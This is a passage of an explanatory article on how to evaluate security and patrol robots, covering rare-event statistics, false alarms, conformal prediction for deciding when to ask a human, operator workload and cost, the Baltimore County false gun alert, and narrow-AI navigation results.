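Chicago's transit authority is more optimistic. In 2024 it began testing software that searches camera images for guns, and in early 2026 it was about to expand the program. In CBS News' *CTA planning to expand AI gun detection technology* (2026), the authority's head of security reports "really good results" but gives no figures.

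### Thirty incidents take 900 nights

Rarity also makes it hard to build a detector. The hypothetical patrol passes 730,000 people a year and meets about 12 incidents, so one robot would need over 80 years to film 1,000. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) argues that rarity is especially harmful when situations can vary in many ways. A theft can differ in the thief's clothes, the lighting, the camera angle and the item stolen. If incidents vary in ten respects, with three possibilities for each, there are 59,049 combinations, and a dozen examples a year cover almost none of them.

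Testing takes nearly as long. Suppose the detector has caught every one of *n* real incidents. If its true miss rate is *m*, the probability of such a perfect record is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still gives the record a 5% chance satisfies

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. It comes from medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* uses it to warn surgeons who claim that their operations have no complications.

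To show a miss rate below 10%, the detector must therefore catch about 30 incidents in a row. The hypothetical patrol needs 900 nights, or two and a half years, to encounter that many. Even a detector that misses only 5% of incidents has a 21% chance of catching all 30. If the maker updates the software in the meantime, the earlier incidents will not have tested the new version.

The false-positive rate is much quicker to measure because the robot passes 2,000 harmless people every night. But when incidents are rare, even a tiny uncertainty in that rate matters. In a medical example in *The First Positive*, a test has produced no false positives in 13,000 cases. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate is between zero and 3 in 13,000. The condition is so rare that anywhere from 1.7% to 100% of positive results could be true.

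*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using the upper limit in decisions. A client who assumes a 10% miss rate after the robot catches 30 out of 30 is being cautious, but may pay for guards he doesn't need. If he had started by treating every miss rate as equally likely, he would now expect about 3%. Another common starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, gives 1.6%, and the article warns that such assumptions can conflict. It recommends starting from what is already known. For a robot, that could be the same detector's results at similar sites, if the maker publishes them.

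### What Dublin's zero means

Vugrincic reported that Dublin's robot identified no criminal incidents in 291 days. That count alone doesn't show whether the robot was unable to detect crimes, scared offenders away, or patrolled a quiet garage.

The robot found no incidents in the garage, so it is very unlikely that incidents were frequent and the robot was good at detecting them. If an incident had occurred every 30 days and the robot had detected 90% of them, it would have found about nine, and the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 6,000. With one incident a year, the chance of finding none is roughly 49%, even with a good detector.

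When a search finds no incidents, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thorough the search was, how many cases it covered and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives burglary as an example. If 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, burglary is probably rare there, but the same answer from only 10% of residents is much weaker evidence. A security robot's coverage is also partial, since a robot on one floor of a garage can't film the others and films little while it charges.

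A few records would have separated the explanations:

| Record | Robot detects nothing | Quiet garage | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police reports and damage claims during the patrols | Incidents the robot missed | Hardly any | Fewer than before |
| The same records for earlier years | About as many | Hardly any | More |
| Similar garages without a robot | No difference in trend | No difference in trend | No such fall |
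| Staged incidents | Missed | Detected | Detected |

A before-and-after comparison also needs enough incidents. LA Metro aimed to reduce arrests for carrying weapons by 30% during its extended trial at Norwalk station, according to its *Improving Access Control* (2025). The station had three such arrests in the previous 12 months and none in the 60 days of screening. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of no arrests in 60 days would have been about 61%. The goal is also odd, because a scanner that works should at first lead to more arrests.

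Allison Perkins-Cohen, chief of staff for Baltimore's schools, said that the scanners seemed to be a deterrent because they were not finding many weapons. She may be right, but if finding weapons would also count as success, no result can count against the system. As 404 Media reported, Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that visible cameras on robots can deter crime, but that it is unclear whether robots prevent or solve crimes better than people do.

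### Some odd event is always happening

A public place produces many kinds of odd event, and most of them seldom occur. Engineers call these rare kinds the long tail. Suppose 1,000 different odd things can happen in a station, each on average once every 1,000 nights. A robot would meet any particular one about every three years, but the chance that at least one of them happens tonight is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

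After a year of patrols, the robot would have encountered only about 31% of the 1,000 kinds of event. Each further year of recordings adds fewer new kinds, because more of the events are repeats.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case need not be difficult, even if the developers never saw one like it. For example, a person detector may well detect a man in a gorilla costume because he still looks enough like a person. Other cases, such as a mostly hidden pedestrian, are hard however common they are. But nobody can list all the rare cases in advance, and any left out still add to the risk.

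A fixed list of forbidden events therefore misses some incidents. In tests for *Cerberus* (2025), a system for finding unusual events in video, checking events against such a list found less than 30% of the anomalies. The paper proposes learning what is normal instead, as the STRANDS robot did. This can catch events that nobody listed.

A robot that flags every unusual event also flags the harmless ones. The hypothetical station has about 30 harmless unusual events a month and one real incident, so even if the robot detected unusual events perfectly, about 97% of its alerts would be false alarms.

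Real detectors of unusual events do far worse. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested such detectors, built on off-the-shelf image features, on several video collections. With the threshold set to catch 90% of anomalous frames, the median was about 31,931 false alarms an hour. An hour of video at ten frames a second has only 36,000 frames, so the detectors flagged nearly nine frames in ten, and choosing frames at random would have worked almost as well.

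The figure overstates the operator's workload because it counts individual frames, while a working system would merge a run of flagged frames into one alert. But merging can't help much when almost every frame is flagged. Even detectors tested on the same collection they were trained on produced a median of 26,406 false alarms an hour. AUC, the score in the paper's title, averages over all thresholds, so a detector can have a respectable AUC and still produce false alarms at rates like these.

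### Staged incidents and simulation

A client who can't wait 900 nights can stage incidents instead. In its extended trial, LA Metro had armed officers walk through the scanners every hour, and the scanners detected their guns in 199 of 200 tests. By a calculation like the rule of three, the miss rate for such guns is probably below 2.4%. The screening found one real gun between April and August 2025, and at that rate it would take more than 80 years to find 200.

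The tests show that the scanners detect an officer's service pistol. They are weaker evidence that the scanners would detect a small pistol in a rucksack next to a laptop, which is a harder case and perhaps a more likely one. The 200 tests are also less informative than tests of 200 different people with different guns would be, because the rule of three assumes independent cases. Similarly, a client who sends the same colleague past a robot 30 times in the same coat learns little about how the robot handles other people.

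LA Metro also tested four programs that scan ordinary camera images for drawn guns, which is closer to what a robot does. Staff held up realistic replicas in front of the cameras at Union Station while it was closed to the public. The best program detected a full-size replica pistol every time. The worst, which was the only one without a person checking its alerts, flagged walking canes and bicycles as weapons under certain lighting.

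The tests took place in an empty station, with no crowd to hide the gun and few canes to set off false alarms, so they measured detection under easy conditions and barely measured the false-positive rate. LA Metro wants further tests with different crowds, different weather and older cameras. Running the software silently during opening hours would measure the false-positive rate. Staging incidents in a busy station would measure detection in a crowd, but they couldn't involve someone waving a realistic gun among passengers.

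Unannounced trials would test a security robot better than a demonstration would. Someone could leave a bag in the concourse or enter a closed corridor on a random night, and the client could record whether the robot detected the bag or the intruder and how soon a guard arrived. This would test the operator as well as the robot, but only on incidents that somebody thought of, staged by people with no real reason to avoid detection.

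Simulation can produce far more cases. Recordings of traffic often contain only typical behaviour, so Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, modelled drivers as choosing sensibly but with limited ability. They fitted the model to real driving data and used it to generate new situations and estimate how often rare ones occur.

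A model of ordinary behaviour simulates mistakes most convincingly, because a driver who misjudges a gap is behaving almost normally. It does not predict a thief who takes advantage of the robot passing every 20 minutes. Once a guard had described the trick, a simulator could include it and vary the thief's clothes, timing and route thousands of times.

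## Recognising the limits of its knowledge and calling a person

Developers cannot stage or simulate every trick a thief might try, so a patrolling robot will encounter situations it was not prepared for. It could still avoid many errors if its software detected when an answer was doubtful and passed the question to a person. This requires a reliable measure of uncertainty and a person who answers in time.

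### Confident about a Christmas tree

Most classifiers output a probability with each answer. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a detector is well calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. In the hypothetical patrol with one incident per 60,000 people, a detector that gave everyone a probability of 1 in 60,000 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never single anyone out.

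Calibration also holds only for the kind of data on which engineers checked it. Take a toy classifier that tells people from dogs by the height *h* of a shape in metres:

$$P(\text{person}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(h-1)}}$$

The classifier's training data contained nothing taller than 2 m. It gives a shape of 1.8 m a 96% probability of being a person, which is reasonable. But it gives a three-metre Christmas tree 99.97%, a higher probability for an object less like its training data. This happens because the formula depends only on how far a shape's height is above or below the dividing line at 1 m, and the tree is far above it. The classifier also can't output "neither", because the probabilities of its two answers must add up to one. Real networks use thousands of features instead of one, but their last step often has the same form and can fail in the same way.

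Out-of-distribution detection is a separate check for kinds of input that were absent from the training data or very rare in it. For the toy classifier, a rule that flags anything taller than 2 m would be enough. For camera images, the software can compare a picture's features with those of the training pictures and flag the picture if they differ greatly.

Such a check may call an operator about every new poster yet miss a thief in a cleaner's uniform, who looks familiar. It also may not help when a person detector misses someone in the dark, because the detector draws no box around them and so has no doubtful result to pass on. A check on the whole image could at least flag it as too dark to rely on.

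### Answering only when sure

In selective prediction, the software answers only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. The numbers below are invented, for 1,000 scenes:

| Confidence needed to answer | Scenes the robot decides | Robot's errors | Scenes passed to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 0 |
| 80% | 800 | 32 (4%) | 200 |
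| 95% | 500 | 5 (1%) | 500 |

The error rate falls only because low-confidence answers are wrong more often. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the robot would still get 10% of its remaining scenes wrong at every threshold, and the operator would have more work for no benefit.

The table doesn't show how to choose a threshold that keeps errors below a promised level. Conformal prediction does this, even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated.

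### Conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a robot has to label objects in a corridor as a trolley, a bag, a bin or a person, and the client wants the right label among the robot's answers at least 90% of the time. Engineers then

1. collect 19 labelled scenes that the network did not train on,
2. give each scene a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label,
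3. sort the scores and take the 18th smallest as the cut-off, say 0.80, and
4. let the robot output every label whose own score is no higher than that, which here means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

If only one label passes, the robot acts on it. If several pass, it asks a person to choose.

| New scene | Trolley | Bag | Bin | Person | Labels that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
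| Clear view | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Trolley | Continues |
| Partly hidden | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Trolley, bag | Asks |
| Nearly dark | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 | Trolley, bag, bin | Asks |

The argument for the 90% is short. Put the new scene's score together with the 19 old ones. If the new scene is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 20 positions from lowest to highest. The correct label passes if that position is among the lowest 18, and 18 out of 20 is 90%. In general, with *N* scenes and a permitted error rate *ε*, the cut-off is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, and the set of answers *C(x)* satisfies

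$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

This coverage guarantee holds whatever the network's quality, because a worse network produces larger sets, which makes the robot call a person more often.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 scenes that the engineers might have collected. About one such set in 20 gives a cut-off that covers fewer than 77% of new scenes. Collecting more scenes makes coverage this low less likely.

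The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that every ordering of the old and new scenes is equally probable. A change to the site breaks this assumption. If the corridor gets new lighting and the network then gives the correct label a probability below 0.20 in 40% of scenes, coverage drops to 60%. The robot might not ask for help more often, because the network can give a wrong label a high probability. If it labels a bag "bin" with a probability of 0.97, only "bin" passes the threshold and the robot drives on.

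The guarantee covers all scenes together, so if one scene in 60,000 shows an incident, the robot could get every incident wrong and still be far above 90% overall. Engineers can calibrate on incidents alone, but they need at least nine for a 90% guarantee, and the hypothetical patrol would take about 270 nights to encounter them.

### Robots that ask which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For example, someone might tell a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model assigns each option a probability, and the robot asks a person if more than one passes a cut-off.

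They calibrated the system on 400 labelled examples. Labelling took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several. They also made the setting slightly stricter, so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets.

If a robot makes ten independent decisions and each has a 90% chance of being right, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Its earlier actions also affect what it sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and give it the score of its worst step.

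In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, but the instructions revealed only some of those tastes. The target was to plan 75% of the tasks correctly. Over 50 trials, the robot planned correctly in 76% and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% completed without help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which adds up probabilities until they reach a set total, had the same planning success but asked for help in every trial.

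The guarantee held, but the robot had to ask for help often. Its 92% rate of asking is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. But Ren and colleagues also assumed that the robot had identified every object correctly and that the person always answered truthfully. On a dark platform, the robot may be unsure what the objects are.

A simpler method in the same study was to prompt the language model to output "certain" or "uncertain". This worked well at some success levels, but the user couldn't set the error rate. Prompting the model to list all the plausible options gave the worst results of any method tested.

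A language model can also look for odd things that a detector would mislabel, such as a shop dummy lying on a bench. This second check would be useful, but the patrol prototype that used a vision-language model to explain hazards was slow, and such models can make errors without any sign of uncertainty.

### Which moments to ask about

Recent work mostly concerns vision-language-action models, foundation models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into a robot's movements. *INSIGHT* (2025) describes a system that uses the model's moment-to-moment uncertainty to learn when the robot should ask for help. The paper found conformal prediction useful as a baseline, but concluded that actions that extend over time need methods designed for them.

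*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. The paper's system, R2-VLA, guides the robot's movements using stored examples of similar tasks. A small added network estimates how far the robot's next movement will be from the one an expert would make. If the estimate is too high, the robot asks for help. The table gives the results for one of three robot models, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

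| When the robot asks | Decision points at which it asks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| When the scene looks unlike the stored examples | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| When the model spreads its probability over many movements | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| When the predicted error is large | 49.0% | 72.0% |

Expert help at random moments added less than three percentage points, even though the expert made almost half the decisions. Choosing the moments well added another 6.5 points. An unfamiliar scene was a poor reason to ask for help, because the robot sometimes acted correctly in unfamiliar scenes and wrongly in familiar ones. This suggests that relying on out-of-distribution detection alone is risky, though the evidence comes from a simulated robot arm, whose task is very different from a patrol.

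Engineers set the threshold by running complete tasks and counting the failures. Suppose a client will accept a failure rate of up to 20% and wants at most a 5% chance of approving a threshold that exceeds it. If the engineers try ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, they have ten chances to approve a bad one by luck, so they divide the 5% by ten. A threshold with a true failure rate of 20% can then have at most a 0.5% chance of passing. The robot can therefore fail at most nine of the 100 tasks, so it has to complete at least 91 to show that its true success rate is at least 80%.

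With this method, R2-VLA met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task group. Some targets were modest, such as 40% for long tasks, where the model in the table requested help at 66% of decision points.

R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections and reuses them, which reduced the help it needed and increased the number of tasks it completed. Each stored correction changes how the robot behaves, so the old threshold may no longer be right. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrate on new tasks after every update. This is easy in a simulator. To keep the guarantee, a security company would have to collect and label new scenes at each site whenever the software or the site changed.

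The "expert" in these tests was another trained program. It answered every request at once and never went to get a coffee.

### Twenty robots and four operators

Human operators are slower and can do only one thing at a time. Imagine a control room responsible for 20 robots, each of which asks for help three times an hour. A request takes four minutes, including the time to look at the pictures and write a note. The work per hour is

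$$20 \times 3 \times 4 = 240 \text{ minutes}$$

which is exactly four operators' time. Four operators are nevertheless too few, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. When none come in for a few minutes, the operators can't use that time to answer later requests in advance, so they never catch up after a busy spell. The queue stops growing only because a robot that is already waiting sends no new requests, and such a robot isn't patrolling either.

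The next table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length.

| Operators | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 5 | 80% | 55% | 2 min 13 s |
| 6 | 67% | 28% | 34 s |
| 7 | 57% | 14% | 11 s |

With five operators, a request takes a little over six minutes from start to finish. If a robot stands still until it gets an answer, it loses almost 19 minutes of every hour. A thief who needs three minutes will often have left before the operator finishes looking.

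Robots on the same site also tend to be unsure at the same time. If a rainstorm doubles the number of requests, there is enough work for eight operators, and the six who coped well before cannot keep up. An evacuation would have the same effect when quick responses matter most.

Operators also make mistakes. In the invented table of 1,000 scenes, the strictest threshold gives the fewest errors, five, if the operator is never wrong. If the operator gets one request in ten wrong, the 95% threshold leads to 55 errors and the 80% threshold to 52, even though the stricter setting more than doubles the operator's work. The result might be worse still if hundreds of harmless requests make the operator careless.

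A robot also needs a connection to call anyone. Radio reception is poor in concrete garages and underground stations, and San Antonio's airport robot reportedly had trouble sending reliable video and audio. Designers must decide what a robot does when nobody answers. Stopping is usually safe, unless the robot is blocking a fire exit. Continuing the patrol and saving the footage is better for evidence, but nobody responds to the incident. If the control room loses its own connection, all 20 robots lose access to help at the same time.

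### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Even a quick and correct human check may not stop a response. On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at a group of teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after gun-detection software had raised an alert about a student with a bag of crisps. The software, made by Omnilert, searched images from the schools' existing cameras. No robot was involved, but a security robot's alert would pass through the same kind of chain.

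Two groups of people are supposed to check an alert. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilert?*, Omnilert's own staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before passing them to school security, who decide whether to involve the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), issued jointly with the police and a county councilman, gives the times:

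| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert alert reaches the school system |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The officers came 17 minutes after the cancellation. They handcuffed and searched the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen, and found the crisp bag. (An article by CBS News, *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, puts the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the official timeline.)

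The two human checks of the same alert had opposite results. In *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, told The Baltimore Banner that the company's team had verified the image because it closely resembled someone holding a gun. He blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. Allen also saw the image and said it looked like a bag of chips. The school system's reviewers reached the same conclusion within two minutes. If Mitchell is right that most people would still see a gun, having a person look at one picture is only a modest improvement on the software.

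The reviewers' decision did not prevent a police response. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video and zoomed in. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

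The school system says it sends such alerts to principals for awareness only, and that they should have contacted the central security office. But a principal who receives a picture of a possible gunman on her own campus will probably want to act. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had received the promised training, because nobody could produce attendance records.

Information about the alert's uncertainty was also lost before the police responded. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to the students' complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. Even if that rating was accurate, it left a one in ten chance that the object was harmless, but by the time the police drove to the school they believed they were responding to a person with a weapon. If such ratings are typical, the 90% can hardly have been calibrated as the probability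 of a real threat, since fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts in the county required a call to the police.

Omnilert at first said the system had operated as designed, and the superintendent at the time agreed. They were right in the narrow sense that the software flagged an object and sent it to people for review. Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They want a court to bar the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has ruled on their allegations. Omnilert has since apologised to the students. In a statement in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the company argues that missing a real gun is the worst outcome and that "a canceled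 alert must stay canceled".

Software can enforce that last demand. The link could have opened on the word "cancelled" instead of the picture, or the system could have withheld the alert from the principal until a reviewer confirmed it. The second option protects better against false alarms but delays the warning to people who may be near a real gunman. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts, replace the text messages with Omnilert's app and train staff twice a year.

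A person who only reviews alerts can't catch a threat that the software misses. The same company's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, when a student shot and killed another student and then himself. It raised no alert because the gun was not in view of the cameras it was monitoring, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). The shooter fired ten shots in 17 seconds, so even an alert at the first shot would have left no time for a person to review it.

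### What a call costs

For ordinary patrols, the main question is whether the calls cost less than the guard the robot replaces. If a robot makes *r* requests an hour of *s* minutes each, and operators earn *W* an hour and are busy for a share *u* of their time, the operators' pay per robot per hour is

$$\frac{r\,s}{60\,u}\,W$$

If a robot makes three requests an hour, each takes a person four minutes, and the people answering are busy 80% of the time and cost $30 an hour, their help costs $7.50 per robot each hour. The robot itself costs $9 an hour, which brings the total to $16.50, compared with perhaps $36 for a guard. At these rates, the robot can make almost 11 requests an hour before it costs as much as the guard.

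But a robot that can't intervene does only part of a guard's job. If the client keeps one guard to respond to incidents for every two robots, each robot costs another $18 an hour, bringing the total to $34.50. That is only $1.50 less than a guard costs, and a fourth request per hour would make the robot more expensive.

Asking for help works well when requests are rare and short, as they were for Sobi, the guide robot in Hannover. Sobi called a supervisor nine times in 12 days, so one person could look after many such robots. The legged robot in the forest trials needed someone to take over about every 60 metres, so each robot like it would need its own full-time operator.

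The operator must also know something the robot doesn't. An airport employee who can look up whose card opened a door can settle the question in seconds. An operator who sees only a picture of a man beside a ticket machine has to guess, as the robot would, and the client pays for that guess. The operator could question the man through the loudspeaker, but in a busy station that would mean questioning hundreds of people a day.

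## Narrow AI: does the fault lie in task-specific design?

A robot often has to call a person because its software is mostly narrow AI. Missy Cummings sees little prospect of improvement. In an email quoted by 404 Media, she wrote that AI and robots for security "have had a long problematic history" and that she did not see this changing "anytime soon". She was speaking generally, and the article paraphrases most of her other remarks. Together they amount to this argument:

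1. Public places keep producing situations that are unfamiliar to the software.
2. Narrow systems do badly in unfamiliar situations.
3. Security work consists largely of judging such situations.
4. Robots that rely on narrow systems will therefore do security work badly, and this will not change soon.

Cummings did not number her points, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right.

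### From skills to expertise

Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, explains in more detail what she thinks machines can take over. She adds expertise to the top of Jens Rasmussen's scale, which divides human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge. Her examples come from aviation, and the patrol tasks in the table are not hers.

| Level | Cummings's example | Comparable patrol task | Her advice |
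|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Keeping an aircraft at the right height and speed | Following a route without hitting anything | Best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule | Finding the right procedure when an engine light comes on | Raising an alert about a person in a closed zone | Possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge | Deciding to land on the Hudson River after losing both engines | Deciding whether someone on a bench needs help | Software can organise and filter the data |
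| Expertise | Handling a failure after having dealt with many different ones | Calming a quarrel that may turn violent | People reason better, with software as a teammate |

The scale's second axis is uncertainty. Autopilots fly better than people because their instruments measure height and speed reliably and the software can correct any error at once. Driving is also mostly a skill, but it depends on vision, and in 2014 Cummings considered computer vision too unreliable for many changing environments. At a National Academies event, she said that expertise under high uncertainty is especially hard to automate.

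She does not think narrow machines are bad in themselves. One of her examples of a successful one is the driverless mining truck, which shuttles between fixed points day and night. The trucks repeat their routes so exactly that engineers had to program in some variation to stop them from wearing ruts in the road. She also points out that people find it hard to concentrate on a monitoring task for more than 20 to 30 minutes, which is an argument for giving a machine the night patrol.

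Cummings recommends that people and software work together on tasks that rely on rules and knowledge. In one experiment she cites, an operator who coached a highly automated group of search robots got results up to 50% better than the automation alone. A security robot backed by a control room roughly follows this advice. *Informing Autonomous System Design* (Cummings, 2018) presents the framework again as a way to divide work between people and autonomous systems.

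### Unfamiliar for which job?

Public places keep producing new situations because so many rare events are possible, but a new situation is only a problem if it matters to the robot's task. If a man walks through the station with a parrot on his shoulder, a cleaning robot only has to avoid him, while a robot looking for suspicious behaviour also has to decide whether carrying a parrot is suspicious.

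Judgment is a larger part of the job for some security guards than for others. The official lists of their duties don't show how much of a shift they spend judging people. At Willesden Green station, only a few hundred of the year's alerts led to an announcement about the yellow line, so supervisors probably decided quickly in most cases that nothing needed doing.

Security robots also leave most of the judgment to people, as Salem's did. Cummings's argument is therefore strong against replacing guards with robots, but much weaker against using a robot as a moving camera.

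### Driving down a strange pavement

A delivery robot has the narrow job of travelling to an address, but it does this in an open place, on public pavements. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) measured how well small research robots do the driving part of this job in places absent from their training data.

The training data came from a game in which members of the public steer real pavement robots over the internet. The cleaned data contained 4,565 hours of driving at 161 locations in 35 countries. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players. Without a map or laser data, it uses the latest picture from the front camera and the distance and direction to the goal to output ten driving commands for the next second.

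The tests covered 125 km in all, with many versions run at sites in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. The table compares three versions. The first was trained without data from the test sites, and the second was also trained on 25 hours of driving at each site. The third was a set of separate networks, each trained only on the 25 hours from its own site.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Time per 100 m | Distance to first failure |
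|---|---|---|---|
| 153 other locations | 0.86 | 226 s | 64 m |
| 153 other locations and the test sites | 0.67 | 220 s | 123 m |
| The test site only | 1.86 | 210 s | 39 m |

The network trained elsewhere needed fewer than half as many interventions as those trained only on the test site. Part of the difference comes from one single-site network that drove only straight ahead and never succeeded; the researchers could not determine why. The single-site networks also tended to repeat the routes they had learned regardless of the goal, while the large-scale ones learned to avoid obstacles and stop for pedestrians.

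Narrow systems therefore don't always do badly in unfamiliar situations. Suomela and colleagues' network can only drive to a point, but its training data were varied, and it drove at an unfamiliar site almost as well as a network trained there. Training a security robot on data from a single lobby may be a worse mistake than building a detector that does only one thing.

The robot still needed help about once every 116 metres. At its average speed, it would travel about 1.6 km in an hour and need roughly 14 interventions. In the earlier cost example, a robot became as expensive as a guard at about 11 requests an hour, though rescuing a stuck robot may take less than the four minutes assumed there. The count excludes interventions for deliberate harassment and for precautionary stops to let vehicles pass. The most common failure was leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn. Suomela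 and colleagues do not report a separate collision rate, because a collision counted as a failure only if the robot could not free itself.

More data helps slowly. The failure rate fell roughly in proportion to

$$N^{-0.229}$$

where *N* is the number of training locations. Doubling *N* multiplies the failure rate by 2^−0.229, or about 0.85, a reduction of 15%. To halve the failures, engineers would need about 20 times as many locations. A tenfold reduction would take more than 20,000 times as many, over three million places when starting from 153. Nobody should trust the curve that far, but it suggests that recording more pavements will not be enough to make such a robot reliable. More hours at the same locations hardly helped at all.

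A security robot has an advantage over these robots because it patrols the same site every night and can carry a map and a laser. In *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026), a robot with wheels on its legs used a laser to locate itself and completed a 270.9-metre outdoor competition course. The course had three ledges and more than ten kinds of ground, including grass slopes, shrubs and stone steps, and people and props changed between runs. On competition day the robot completed all six runs by itself. It placed third, although it was the only finalist to cover the required terrain fully autonomously.

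The robot succeeded in all six trials, but with so few trials, its true success rate could still be as low as 61%. It had also driven the course the evening before. The result shows that a robot built for one task can handle rough ground and moving people, at least over 1.6 km in total, which a patrol robot would cover in a single night.

### Software against gamers

The Earth Rover Challenge compares autonomous software with people who drive the same small robots over the internet. Each mission has a difficulty rating from 1 to 10, and a team scores that many points if its robot gets within 15 metres of the checkpoint. Teams can run their software on as many outside computers as they like, because the robot only streams its camera and sensor data and receives commands. The signal's round trip between robot and computer takes about half a second.

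| Edition | Best software | Best human | Software's share of the same year's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15.4 | 42.0 | 37% |
| 2025 | 23.78 | 30.0 | 79% |

The organisers' chart shows 57% for 2025 because it compares both years with the 2024 human record. Software gained on humans by either calculation, but the missions may have differed in difficulty, and part of the rise to 79% comes from the lower human score in 2025.

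In 2025, eight AI teams competed with five human gamers in eight cities, according to *2nd Place in the 2025 Earth Rover Challenge!*, a post by a member of the Tampere University team. The winning software came from the National University of Singapore. According to NUS Computing, it uses SAM2, a general model for separating a picture into objects and surfaces, to predict which ground the robot can cross, and then combines possible paths.

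The human drivers operated the same robots remotely, so, like the software, they could not look behind a pillar. Their better performance suggests that driving along an unfamiliar pavement takes more than the simple feedback skill at the bottom of Cummings's scale. For example, a person who sees scaffolding ahead can guess that there is a way round it on the other side of the street.

### Seventy-two robots in Beijing's parks

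Beijing's parks divide the work among many specialised machines. Global Times reports that sanitation workers at the Summer Palace mark an area on a phone and choose a cleaning mode, and a robot starts within 30 seconds. Guide robots follow preset routes, while other machines catch mosquitoes, monitor pests or cut weeds in the water. Yuyuantan Park has 11 robots, including the patrol robot that reminds smokers of the ban. That robot has more than ten AI models on board, so even its short list of duties requires several narrow systems.

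The parks chose these machines after trials at Yuyuantan, where 18 companies tested 23 devices over two years. Those that adapted well gradually went to other parks. Such trials are a sensible way to find out which narrow tasks a robot can do in an open place. A mosquito trap that imitates human breath, for example, can work without any information about why people are in the park.

Global Times is a state newspaper, and its article gives no figures for failures, collisions or help from staff, or for how many of the 23 devices the parks rejected. It shows that officials consider the robots worth using, but not how well they work. The city's parks authority plans to collect operating data from all of them, which could resolve that question if it publishes the results.

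The robot dogs that measure air quality at LaGuardia and Pittsburgh airports have a similar advantage, because they can wait whenever someone blocks their way and their readings don't depend on what that person intends. The Earth Rover scores come from competition organisers, and people independent of the robot's developers organised the outdoor course. Suomela and colleagues tested their own software, but reported its failure rates and released the trained networks for others to check. The parks and airports have so far offered only descriptions of their robots.

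### How an instruction becomes a movement

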